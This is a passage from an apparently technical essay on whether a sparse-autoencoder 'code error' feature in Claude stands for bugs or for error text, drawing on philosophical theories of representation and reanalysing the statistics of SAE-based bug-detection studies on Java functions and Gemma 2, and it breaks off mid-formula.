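Another approach is based on a state's function. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. A heart is therefore malfunctioning if it stops pumping, but not if it is merely quiet. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander used functions of this kind to explain how a mental state can be wrong. If a state's function is to stand for bugs, its activity on harmless code is an error, however often that happens.

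The standard example is a frog that snaps its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past. Usually this is a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet thrown by an experimenter. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea and asks what kept the habit going. It lasted because enough of the small dark things were flies, or at least nutritious, and not because they were dark. The frog's task is therefore to catch food, and it fails when it catches a pellet.

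Millikan and Neander disagree about what the signal in the frog's brain stands for. Millikan looks at the signal's consumer, the part of the animal that uses it. Snapping benefits the frog only if it eats food as a result, so the signal stands for food and is wrong when a pellet triggers it. Neander looks at the signal's producer, the eye and nerve cells that generate it. These responded as they should to a small dark moving thing, so the signal was correct and the frog was unlucky. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that theories like Neander's usually don't count an uncooperative environment as a source of misrepresentation.

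The code error feature sits halfway up the network, so the layers below it are its producer and the layers above it are its consumer. Here is a possible counterpart of the pellet:

```python
from settings import *
print(TIMEOUT)
```

Suppose the lower layers check whether each name has a visible definition. `TIMEOUT` is defined in another file, so the feature activates even though the program runs. On Neander's view, the feature stands for a name without a visible definition, so it is correct here. On Millikan's view, what it stands for depends on the condition under which the later layers' use of this activity has led to good predictions. If that condition is a failure or an error message, the feature misrepresents this program.

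A language model has no evolutionary history, but training can play the same role. Shea counts learning from feedback, along with natural selection, among the processes that can determine what counts as success for a system. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply a theory of this kind to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarizes their two conditions. An internal state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The model doesn't need direct contact with the world through cameras or limbs.

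Many people find this hard to accept for a model trained only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two castaways. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually sends its own replies. Since it has never come across a coconut, its signal for "coconut" doesn't seem to be about coconuts.

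Code is an easier case than coconuts because a program is itself text, so the model receives the faulty object and not just a description of it. Whether a name is undefined usually depends only on that text and the rules of Python. The text doesn't show the program running, though it often includes the printed output, and it includes the programmer's intention only if somebody wrote it down. The octopus argument is therefore a weak objection to a feature for undefined names and a more serious one to a feature for code that doesn't do what the programmer intended.

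Williams considers an indirect connection from things to internal states, through words, but sees an obstacle to this because people constantly write about things that are absent or imaginary. Error messages are more reliable than most words in this respect, because Python normally prints a NameError only after failing to find a name.

The feature's case is more complicated than the frog's because training selected Claude's weights but not the autoencoder's dictionary, which came later. The feature's direction can have a function only if Claude's own layers write to it and read from it, and steering tests only whether they read from it.

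### What the rest of the model does with the feature

On functional role theories, what a state stands for depends on what causes it and what it causes, not on its history. The clamping experiments show that the code error feature can change Claude's output, but they don't show what role it normally plays. If the later layers used the feature only to make error messages more probable, its role would be to signal a kind of text. If they also used it when Claude reviews a function or proposes a repair, those uses would have the fault in the code in common. Harding adds that roles within a model can't by themselves connect it to things outside it, so a functional role theory also needs a link to those things, such as a causal one.

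Harding draws on several of these theories to propose three testable criteria. A pattern of activity represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

A researcher can meet the information criterion by finding a probe that predicts the property well on new inputs. The test for use is more demanding because the researcher has to reduce the information about the property, leave everything else in the vector unchanged, and see whether the model does worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so Harding requires the intervention to make every plausible probe less certain. A vector also carries information about many properties at once. If a researcher removes the information that "man" is singular in "The man with the children",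 the model may choose the wrong verb because the change also damaged information about the sentence's grammar.

The published experiments that clamp the code error feature don't meet this standard, because they do far more than remove it. A cleaner experiment would set the feature to the value it usually has on correct code, then train new probes on the altered activity. If these probes could no longer detect the bugs but could still identify names and types, any decline in Claude's performance would be good evidence that Claude uses the feature.

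Harding illustrates the misrepresentation criterion with BERT, an older language model, which classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. BERT may represent "waltzes" as a verb, causing its later layers to process the word as one and produce the wrong verdict. Similarly, Claude might reject the program with `TIMEOUT` because the feature is active there.

Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent something. The state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behavior related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behavior. Behavior is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. Harding ties a representation to a single task, and Yetman objects to this. A map of Toronto helps its owner get from any point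 in the city to any other, and a feature that stands for bugs should likewise help with more than predicting tracebacks.

Yetman does not include misrepresentation as a criterion. A driver who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, so accuracy alone doesn't explain success. And a map that is right only about the highways is good enough for someone who never leaves them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the criterion redundant for beliefs.

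For the bug feature, though, misrepresentation is worth keeping as a criterion. The feature could meet Yetman's four conditions for all three of "bug", "error message ahead" and "bug or oddity", because these usually occur together. Yetman deliberately takes no position on whether language models represent the world or only text. Choosing among the three descriptions requires finding cases where they don't all apply and determining which one makes sense of the model's failures.

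Williams approaches the same problem through what he calls exploitation. He writes about structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things, as distances on a map mirror distances in a city. But his two requirements for exploitation also make sense for a single feature. The first, causal sensitivity, is that later processing must respond to differences in the internal states. Slight differences in color among neurons might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. The second is that the correspondence must explain the system's success. Activity in a frog's brain might by chance mirror the distances between asteroids, but that would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

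Steering shows that changing the code error feature changes Claude's output. It doesn't show whether Claude succeeds because the feature matches faults in the code or because it matches error messages, since either match would improve Claude's predictions.

### Bugs or error messages?

The feature's training history makes it hard to say whether the feature stands for bugs. In pre-training, the long first stage of training on ordinary text, the loss at each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Suppose a session with a misspelled name continues with a traceback, and the feature's activity raises the probability of "Traceback" from 0.1 to 0.8. The loss at that token falls from 2.30 to 0.22, and training strengthens the connections responsible. The gain would have been the same if the same traceback had followed a flawless program,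 because the loss depends only on the probability of the next token and not on whether the code has a fault.

This suggests that the feature's function is to signal error text. When a teacher crashes a program on purpose, the feature's activity lowers the loss by making the traceback more probable, although nobody has made a mistake. When `add` subtracts by mistake, Python prints −1 without a traceback, so the same activity would have raised the loss. Training on terminal sessions alone would therefore have taught the model to keep such a feature inactive on silent bugs.

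Williams reaches a similar conclusion about pre-training in general, using an imaginary case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw". This is now false, but it is still what people are most likely to write, so the model has succeeded by the standard of pre-training. The same thing would happen with code if a new version of Python accepted `1 + "2"`. A model that still predicted a TypeError would be wrong about the program, although for a while its prediction would match most of the text that contains such lines.

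Later training can introduce a different standard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training favors the kind they prefer. Williams argues that this selects answers because of what they mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière also rely on RLHF, although *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that they allow some grounding in limited domains without it. For code, raters who run both programs and prefer the one that works select against bugs as such, including silent ones, while raters who only read the programs select code that looks right. The feature may also have formed before this stage, since related directions in other models existed before those models were trained to follow instructions. Feedback could then have preserved the feature for a different reason than the one that led it to form.

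Those who think the feature stands for bugs can reply that the frog's nerve cells helped it leave offspring by tracking food, yet nobody says the cells stand for offspring. A feature could likewise reduce the model's loss on error text by tracking bugs. Williams allows for intermediate steps of this kind. For example, a model imitating someone who knows little geography might start from the true capital and then change it to a wrong answer.

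The reply is most convincing for programs the model has never seen. To predict the last line of a traceback, such as `NameError: name 'rihgt' is not defined`, a model has to register that the program will fail, that the failure is a missing name, and which name it is. A stored list of programs and their outputs wouldn't help with a new program, just as a multiplication table up to 12 × 12, in Yetman's example, doesn't contain 13 × 12.

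But this argument is about the whole model. The code error feature contributes one number per token, which could indicate to later layers that something is wrong but hardly which name is missing. That information must come from elsewhere in the residual stream. So even if Claude as a whole has to track what is wrong with a program, this feature might only make error text in general more likely.

A model could also succeed on new programs by relying on superficial cues. Yetman describes a simple English-to-French translator that sorts words by pairs of letters. It has never encountered "kitty", but it answers *chaton* because the word shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten". Yetman argues that even this system represents something, namely letter pairs. The example also shows that a system can translate a new word correctly without representing its meaning. A model could similarly get new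 programs right just because they resemble ones that failed.

The more often a cue is wrong, the more a model can reduce its training loss by tracking the actual fault as well. Let E be whether an error message follows and C whether the cue is present. A model that has only the cue can't get its average loss on E below H(E | C), so tracking the fault can reduce the loss by at most that amount. If the cue is right 98 percent of the time, whether present or absent, H(E | C) is about 0.10 nats. If it is right 80 percent of the time, H(E | C) is about 0.50 nats, so the maximum reduction is about five times as large.

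Odd spelling is a poor cue for misspelled names, because programmers often use working names like `cnt` and `usr`. Training would therefore favor a check for whether a name is defined, and the feature's activity at `rihgt`, before any error message is due, fits such a check. The characters `1 / 0` nearly always lead to an error, so the model could detect that bug by memorizing the string. But if a program computes `total / count` and `count` became zero three lines earlier, there is no such string, and the model has to track the value of `count`. A model could predict an error from a name like `thisFunctionCrashes` whatever the function contains.

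The reply therefore holds for faults that cause error messages but can't be recognized by their appearance. It doesn't hold where a familiar string or a telling name predicts the error message nearly as well as the fault does. It also doesn't cover silent bugs, which produce no error message. If Claude has learned to detect those, it must have learned from other text, such as code reviews and forum answers that explain what is wrong, or from later training.

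### Conditions for a bug feature

Before looking at the feature, an experimenter has to decide what counts as a bug. Otherwise the disjunction problem returns, because every false alarm can become part of the definition. "Fails when run" and "fails its tests" are both suitable, and a computer can check either of them. The feature then stands for bugs in the chosen sense to the extent that it meets these conditions:

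1. It is more active on faulty programs than on sound ones when the two look equally ordinary. The programs should be new to the model and contain several kinds of fault, including silent bugs if the definition is "fails its tests". An AUROC near 0.5 would count against the feature.

2. It doesn't depend on error text. It should be active on faulty code in a file that ends without any output. It should stay inactive on a correct program such as `print("NameError: name 'x' is not defined")`, which displays an error message on purpose.

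3. The model uses it at normal strength. Moving the feature to its usual value for correct code should make the model worse at handling faulty code, while its information about names, types and the purpose of the function stays the same.

4. It serves more than one task. The same activity should affect whether the model predicts a failure, whether it answers that a function is wrong, and whether it proposes a repair. If only the predicted output changes, the feature is more likely to signal error text.

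5. Its errors explain the model's errors. On a correct program that activates the feature, the model should tend to treat the program as faulty, and lowering the feature to its usual value for correct code should remove the mistake. If the model treats the program as correct anyway, the activity there probably means something other than "bug".

6. Matching the feature to real faults helps more than matching it to appearances. This adapts a test that Williams proposes for knowledge of capitals. The experimenter collects ordinary-looking programs that are faulty and suspicious-looking ones that are sound. In one set of runs, the feature's value follows the real faults; in another, it follows how often similar-looking code comes before an error message. The measure of success should not involve error messages, because a better match with real failures would improve the prediction of those under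 either reading. One could ask the model instead which of two programs is faulty, and compare how often it answers correctly in each set of runs.

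## Bug classifiers on Java functions and the untrained-model control

A faulty function and its repaired version usually look about equally ordinary, so comparing the two comes close to meeting the first condition for a bug feature. Rui Melo and colleagues used such pairs in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*. Their best classifier reached an F1 of 0.89, and they concluded that features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B "capture meaningful semantic distinctions between buggy and secure code". The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, and even untrained networks contain features that look meaningful by a common measure.

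### From function pairs to a classifier

Melo and colleagues took bugs from three datasets, kept only those confined to a single function, and split each dataset into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. Each bug yields two snippets, one buggy and one patched, which gives the test sizes in the table.

| Dataset | Bugs | Origin | Test snippets | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 2023 commits in 55 open-source repositories | 36 | 0.89 (Gemma 2B) |
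| Defects4J | 488 | real bugs in 17 open-source projects | about 195 | 0.76 (GPT-2 Small) |
| HumanEval | 162 | faults inserted on purpose into short programming tasks | about 65 | 0.67 (Gemma 2B) |

They ran each snippet through a model without changing its weights and recorded the residual stream at one layer. An existing SAE, with 24,576 features per layer for GPT-2 and 16,384 for Gemma, converted this into feature activations. They then ranked the features by how much they differed between the two versions on average:

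Δⱼ = (1/p) Σᵢ |fⱼ(buggyᵢ) − fⱼ(patchedᵢ)|

Here p is the number of training pairs and fⱼ is the activation of feature j. The k features with the largest Δ became the input to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that classifies each snippet by majority vote. Each tree sorts snippets by a series of thresholds, such as whether feature 6111 is above 0.8.

The vertical bars make every difference positive, so the ranking ignores which version had the higher value. Suppose feature A is higher by 2 in the buggy version for half the pairs and lower by 2 for the other half, while feature B is always higher by 0.5 in the buggy version. Feature A gets a Δ of 2 and feature B a Δ of 0.5, so A ranks higher, even though A by itself doesn't indicate which version has the bug. The ranking selects features that change when the code is edited, and the forest has to learn from the labels which values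 go with bugs. No step uses the model's own output, so the forest may rely on a combination of features that no later layer of the model uses.

### Reading the scores

Half the snippets are buggy, so a classifier that labels every snippet buggy has an F1 of 0.667. The best score on HumanEval is no higher, so a classifier with no skill could have produced it. Melo and colleagues nevertheless take that score as a sign that Gemma's representations generalize to unseen examples.

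Accuracy would help here, but the paper shows it in a chart and quotes only F1 scores in its text. On balanced data, though, the F1 score F limits what the accuracy can be. If r is the recall, then

accuracy = 1 − r (1/F − 1)

and r must lie between F/(2 − F) and 1. An F1 of 0.67 is therefore compatible with any accuracy from about 50 to 75 percent. An F1 of 0.76 means 68 to 81 percent, and an F1 of 0.89 means 88 to 90 percent. The classifiers for GitBug-Java and Defects4J did have some skill on their test snippets, then, while the one for HumanEval may have had none.

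The highest score, an accuracy of 0.89, is also the least certain. The test set is a fifth of the 90 bugs, which is 18 bugs or 36 snippets, so each snippet changes the accuracy by almost three percentage points. The standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 36), or about 0.05, which gives a margin of roughly ten points in either direction. This margin is approximate because the two snippets in a pair aren't independent. Melo and colleagues also tried many layers and values of k. If 0.89 is the best of these attempts on the test snippets, it is probably too high. For example, twelve classifiers with a true accuracy of 80 percent and independent errors would produce a best score of about 90 percent on 36 snippets.

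The Gemma classifier beat every alternative on GitBug-Java, including classifiers trained on weighted token counts. This is some evidence that the features contain more than a list of the words in the function. The comparison with fine-tuned networks is less informative because those networks have up to 345 million parameters and may have had too little data, with only 72 training pairs from GitBug-Java.

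To test whether the classifiers generalized, Melo and colleagues trained them on one dataset, tested them on another, and reported the relative change in F1. The GPT-2 classifier lost more than the others when moved to HumanEval, but in most other combinations the SAE-based classifiers held up about as well as the fine-tuned networks. However, the relative change in F1 can be small even when a classifier can no longer tell buggy code from correct code. If a classifier scores 0.89 on the original dataset and labels everything buggy on the new one, its F1 falls by only 25 percent, and one that starts at 0.67 would lose almost nothing.

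They also scored classifiers at every layer and looked more closely at layer 0, the first, where the Gemma classifier relied mostly on a few features and the GPT-2 classifier relied on many. They interpret this as a sign that Gemma represents code semantics early. But by then Gemma has applied only one round of attention and one perceptron, which is little computation for working out what a function does. Features that are useful this early more likely reflect which tokens occur and which tokens are near them. A clear rise in the scores toward the middle layers would be better evidence that the model's computation helps the classifier.

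### The slash in the URL

The paper's main example is a function that builds the address of a PostgreSQL database. It joins the prefix `jdbc:postgresql://`, the name of the server and, if there is one, a port number. The two versions differ in what comes next:

```java
// Buggy
url += "/";
if (!StringUtils.isNullOrEmpty(dbname)) {
    url += dbname;
}

// Patched
if (!StringUtils.isNullOrEmpty(dbname)) {
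    url += "/" + dbname;
}
```

When there is no database name, the buggy version returns `jdbc:postgresql://localhost:5432/` and the patched one leaves out the last slash. This is a silent bug, and whether the extra slash is a fault depends on the rest of the program. A feature that detected it would be impressive in a model as small as GPT-2 Small.

Feature 6111 in GPT-2 Small is strongly active around the places where the function joins pieces of the URL. Melo and colleagues conclude that the model can locate code associated with security risks, but the patched version joins pieces of a URL too. Every feature must have exactly the same values in both versions until their tokens first differ, because attention carries information only forward. High activity on the prefix and the server name therefore can't distinguish the buggy function from the repaired one. The feature could be described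 equally well as responding to strings being joined into a URL or as responding to the bug.

To support the second description, the feature would have to be more active on the buggy slash than on the harmless one in `"/" + dbname`. It would also have to stay inactive on correct functions that always add a slash because their specification requires it.

The Gemma example has the same weakness. In a function that chooses between kinds of quotation marks, feature 1987 highlights tokens in the conditional logic, but correct functions contain conditions too. The feature also comes from layer 0, where a feature for such tokens is unsurprising.

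### Features of an untrained network

Melo and colleagues raise a further objection themselves. Researchers had found that SAEs produce interpretable-looking features even from networks that have learned nothing, so the features in their classifier might reflect superficial patterns in the input. The finding comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The ones they used had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and they compared five versions:

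- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training, with its original random weights
- the trained model with new random weights everywhere, matched to the mean and variance of the old ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for single tokens, left in place
- a control in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, even when the same word appears twice

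Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each feature from examples that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage had activated the feature. AUROC measured how often these judgments were right. The randomized models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, across model sizes and layers. This also held when the researchers trained the SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text.

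Random weights can have this effect because they don't erase the identity of the words. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z lists the values of its sources, most of them zero, and D contains the sources' directions. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE can still find the sources. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps preserve this sparse structure and may even sharpen it.

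The printed features show what kind of structure survives. In layer 12 of the largest model before training, one feature activates on "trainers", whether the word means tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. In layer 20 of a randomized version, another activates on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Llama described the "Stark" feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

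Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. They used the entropy −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), where p(t) is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one active equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the randomized models, the entropy was generally low and didn't rise in later layers as it did in the trained model. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still fit their descriptions.

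This difference is also the main point of the replies. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter summarizes responses by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who say that the results are valid but that the automatic scoring partly explains them. Single-word features are the easiest kind to describe and predict. In 2023, Anthropic researchers ran a similar control on a one-layer model and found many single-word features in the random network, but could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues accept this limit in the current version of their paper. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that the features reflect learned computation, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

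A different method separates trained from untrained networks more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in the raw dimensions of a model's activity, without an SAE. The trained models scored 0.80 (Qwen 3.5-4B), 0.76 (Gemma 3-4B) and 0.84 (Mistral 7B), and their randomized counterparts scored 0.61, 0.60 and 0.68. An unsupervised search of 200 candidates per random network found only one feature across all three, and its tokens included "widely", "itched" and "installed". So the similarity that Heap and colleagues found between trained and random networks depends partly on the method and measure, and doesn't mean that the networks are alike inside.

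The Java classifiers could perform well using only features for single words. An SAE trained on a GPT-2 with random weights would probably contain features for common tokens such as `null` and `if`. Repairs often add a check for a missing value, so a forest could learn that functions with more of these tokens are usually the patched ones. It would then classify many functions correctly without any information about what they do. Melo and colleagues didn't test their classifier on features from a random model, so nobody knows how close to 0.89 it would score.

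### Random dictionaries and simple baselines

One can also keep the trained model and randomize the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, also at random values. In a third, they let training adjust each direction, but only within about 37 degrees of its random starting point.

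These restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones. Descriptions of their features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Classifiers that used one feature to recognize a topic, a language or a sentiment were right 69 percent of the time, against 72 percent. In causal editing, where researchers change features to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73, against 0.72.

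Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary explains the classification result, since among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Feature 6111 is one of 24,576, so it isn't surprising that one of them is active near a particular bug. They present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not of SAEs themselves.

They also built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four reconstructed the vectors fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 percent. Most of the features they missed were rare. If SAEs behave this way on real models, a feature for one particular kind of silent bug is among the most likely to be missing.

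SAE features should also be compared with simpler methods. The SAE computes its features from the residual stream, so they can't contain information about bugs that the residual stream lacks. A direct comparison would train the same forest, or an ordinary probe, on the raw vectors, but Melo and colleagues compare their classifiers only with token-based methods and fine-tuned networks. Elsewhere, SAEs did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, according to the commentary *Methodological disaster zone*. Korznikov and colleagues also cite several studies in which SAE features generalized poorly to new tasks. SAE features may still have an advantage on Java bugs, but the published scores don't establish one.

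### Testing a feature's description

A correct description of a genuine bug feature may even get a lower automatic score than a description of a feature for a single word. In *SAEBench*, a language model reads a feature's description and predicts which of 14 passages activate the feature. Ten of the passages are random and four come from texts with known activity. Given the description "the word *papers*", the model only has to look for the word, but given "functions that don't do what they are for", it has to find silent bugs. If it found none and called every passage inactive, it would be right about the ten random ones, or 71 percent of the passages, assuming that the feature was inactive on all ten.

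Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object more generally to describing a feature by the texts that activate it. Such a description captures only a correlation and doesn't specify what changes in the model when the feature is active. They also cite earlier work that found these descriptions superficial and oversimplified. Their alternative uses the weights instead of example texts. They compare the direction that activates a feature with the vectors of all input tokens, which shows which words it responds to. They also compare the direction it writes into the residual stream with the vectors for output tokens, which shows which words it makes more likely.

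By Liu and Deng's criterion, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of output tokens. Such features are most common in the first and last layers. Others mainly affect where the next layer attends, which a list of example texts wouldn't reveal. Liu and Deng checked these predictions by setting individual features to zero. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, removing a feature tied to a group of tokens changed the model's score for that feature's main token more than removing a comparable feature did.

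The same approach would test feature 6111 more fairly than a picture of its activity does. If its input direction mainly matches tokens such as `+`, `url` and `://`, it is probably a feature for joining strings. A researcher could also set the feature to zero while GPT-2 reads the buggy function and measure whether a comment such as "remove the extra slash" becomes less likely. Researchers who studied code-correctness features in Gemma 2 intervened on the model, whereas Melo and colleagues only classified model activity.

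Four changes to the Java study would show where its scores come from:

| Change | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Use a model with random layers and the trained embeddings | The classifier doesn't need anything the layers learned |
| Use an SAE with a random encoder or random directions | The particular features found by training don't matter |
| Train the forest on the raw residual stream | The SAE doesn't help with detection |
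| Train the forest on function length and token counts alone | Surface cues are enough |

A researcher should select the layer and k without using the test functions, and repeat the random versions with several seeds. It would also help to retrain the SAE and check whether the same bug feature returns, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does for GPT-2 features in general.

A large gap between the trained and the random model would be good evidence that training matters. It wouldn't show that the classifier detects faults, because training also teaches a model surface cues, such as which phrases are typical of hasty code. Ruling those out would require buggy and correct functions that don't differ in such cues.

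## Signals read before the code is written

The Java classifiers worked on finished functions. Other researchers use a model's activity after it has read a programming task, but before it has written any code, to predict whether the code will work. These predictions don't show that the model recognizes bugs, because no code exists yet.

### Detecting a fault and forecasting a failure

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the sum of all the numbers in a list except the last. In one attempt it writes `return sum(xs[:-1])`, which is correct. In another it writes `return sum(xs)`, which has a silent bug. A fault detector should respond differently to the two programs, but a signal read from the last token of the prompt is the same for both, because it is fixed before the model starts to write. It can only predict how attempts at this task tend to turn out.

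In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) distinguish two probabilities that a model can estimate. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, judged from the question alone. They trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK). On tasks that asked for a Python function, it reached an AUROC of 0.881 when its training included such tasks and 0.687 when it was trained only on trivia questions. They concede in a footnote that the model could be learning how hard a question is in general instead of whether it knows the answer.

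Task difficulty alone can produce very high scores. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, imagine a model that solves 90 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, with equally many of each. A predictor that uses only whether a task is hard has an AUROC of 0.90 over all attempts, but 0.50 between two attempts at the same task. They also rated real software issues by how many of 16 other models had failed them, and used the rating to predict which runs of seven coding agents would fail. The rating reached a similarly high AUROC of 0.92 without any information about the runs themselves.

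### A failure feature in Gemma 2

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kriz Tahimic and Charibeth Cheng looked for such signals in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their tasks came from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a benchmark of about 1,000 short exercises. Each prompt contained a description of the task, three tests and the line `# Solution:`. The model always generated the most probable next token. Its code counted as correct if it passed all three tests, as it did on 29.9 percent of the problems.

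Tahimic and Cheng recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and converted it into features with existing SAEs. They used half the problems to choose features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for analysis. To choose a feature that predicts failure, they computed a t-statistic for every candidate:

t = (μ_F − μ_S) / √(σ_F² / N_F + σ_S² / N_S)

F stands for the prompts on which the model went on to fail and S for those on which it succeeded. N is the number of prompts in a group, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's activation, counting only prompts where the feature is active. To choose features for steering, they used a separation score instead:

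s = f_F − f_S

Here f is the share of a group's prompts on which the feature is active at all. A feature active on 40 percent of the failures and 20 percent of the successes has a separation score of 0.20. Swapping F and S in either formula gives the version for success.

The best failure feature had a t-statistic of 5.7 and the best success feature 5.1. Both were picked from a very large set of candidates, so these values are weaker evidence than they would be for features chosen in advance. If the SAE at each of Gemma's 26 layers has 16,384 features, there were about 426,000 candidates, less those removed by a filter for general language features. With that many independent candidates and no real signal, the largest t would still be about 4.6. The failure feature's 5.7 is clearly above that, but noise alone would produce a 5.1 or higher in roughly one search out of thirteen.

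The formula also seems to inflate t for rarely active features, because it takes the means over active prompts but divides by the number of all prompts. For a feature active on a tenth of the prompts in each group, t is about √10, or 3.2, times too large, so a reported 5.7 should be 1.8.

Both features had an AUROC of about 0.6 on new problems, which are a better guide. With roughly 390 problems in the analysis set, the standard error for an AUROC of 0.5 is about 0.03, so there is probably a weak signal. The F1 scores were 0.821 for the failure feature and 0.504 for the success feature. Tahimic and Cheng conclude from this difference that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly and has no corresponding representation of correct code.

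The base rate explains most of the difference. Since the model fails 70.1 percent of the problems, a rule that always predicts failure has an F1 of 2 × 0.701 / 1.701 = 0.824. A rule that always predicts success gets 2 × 0.299 / 1.299 = 0.460. The failure feature is therefore slightly worse than no feature at all, and the success feature slightly better. One can also work back from the published percentages to the counts behind them. They all fit a test set of 388 problems, of which the model solved 116:

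| | Failure feature | Success feature |
|---|---|---|
| Problems flagged | 381 | 265 |
| Flagged correctly | 268 of 272 failures | 96 of 116 successes |
| Flagged by mistake | 113 of 116 successes | 169 of 272 failures |
| F1 | 0.821 | 0.504 |
| F1 of flagging everything | 0.824 | 0.460 |

At its threshold, the failure feature flags 98.5 percent of the failures and 97.4 percent of the successes, so it is of little use as a warning. The success feature flags 82.8 percent of the successes and 62.1 percent of the failures. It separates the two groups better, even though its F1 is much lower.

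The same arithmetic accounts for two further findings. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the pass rate to 38.4 percent, and the failure feature's F1 fell from 0.821 to 0.772. The F1 of always predicting failure also falls, from 0.824 to 0.762. When Tahimic and Cheng raised the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, the feature's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986. Temperature acts only after the prompt, so it can change how often the model fails but not the feature's activation. Always predicting failure would score 0.986 if the model failed 97 percent of the time, which is plausible for a small model sampling almost at random. Tahimic and Cheng take the rise as a sign that anomalies remain detectable however random the sampling is, but a higher failure rate could explain it.

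The tokens that the failure feature's direction makes more likely are mostly forms of "none" and "null", and Tahimic and Cheng infer that the feature activates on such irregularities. But a list of promoted output tokens doesn't show which inputs activate a feature, and the input here contains no code written by the model. If the feature does react to `None`, it may be reacting to a test that expects `None` as the answer.

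### Steering and removing the success direction

Weak prediction doesn't rule out a strong effect on the output, so the interventions need separate treatment. Tahimic and Cheng added the direction with the best separation score for success to the residual stream, at the strength that had fixed the most failures in calibration. One of their examples is a function that should count how often each character occurs in a string. Without steering, the model wrote:

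```python
def char_frequency(string):
    return dict.fromkeys(string, 0)
```

This code runs without an error but gives a count of zero for every character. With steering, the model wrote a loop that counts them correctly. So steering can turn a silent bug into working code, which is much more than a formatting change.

Steering fixed only 4.04 percent of the failures and broke 14.66 percent of the successes. Per 1,000 problems, that is about 28 solutions gained and 44 lost, so the pass rate drops from 29.9 to about 28.3 percent. The paper recommends steering only when the failure feature flags a problem. At the published threshold, this would change very little, because the feature also flags 113 of the 116 problems the model gets right.

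Even the 28 gains may have little to do with this particular direction. Without steering, the model repeats its own output exactly, so its rate of fixing failures is zero by construction, and any intervention that fixes a few will beat it. Any disturbance may push some borderline answers from wrong to right. In a separate experiment, Tahimic and Cheng removed a control direction, chosen because it didn't distinguish success from failure, and this fixed 5.5 percent of the failures. Removing a direction is a different operation from adding one, but removing an irrelevant direction repaired more code than steering toward correctness did, which makes it harder to credit the gains to the correctness direction.

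The failure direction did not work. Steering with it made the model fill its code with the digit 8, and the tokens it promotes are mostly variants of "eight". The search selected a steering strength of 287, compared with 29 for the success direction, and at 287 the control feature ruined the output too. Removing the failure direction fixed 2.2 percent of failures, fewer than removing the control feature did.

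The most dramatic result came from removing the success direction. Tahimic and Cheng altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that the model could no longer write anything along the direction. If W is such a matrix and d the direction as a row vector of length one, the new matrix is

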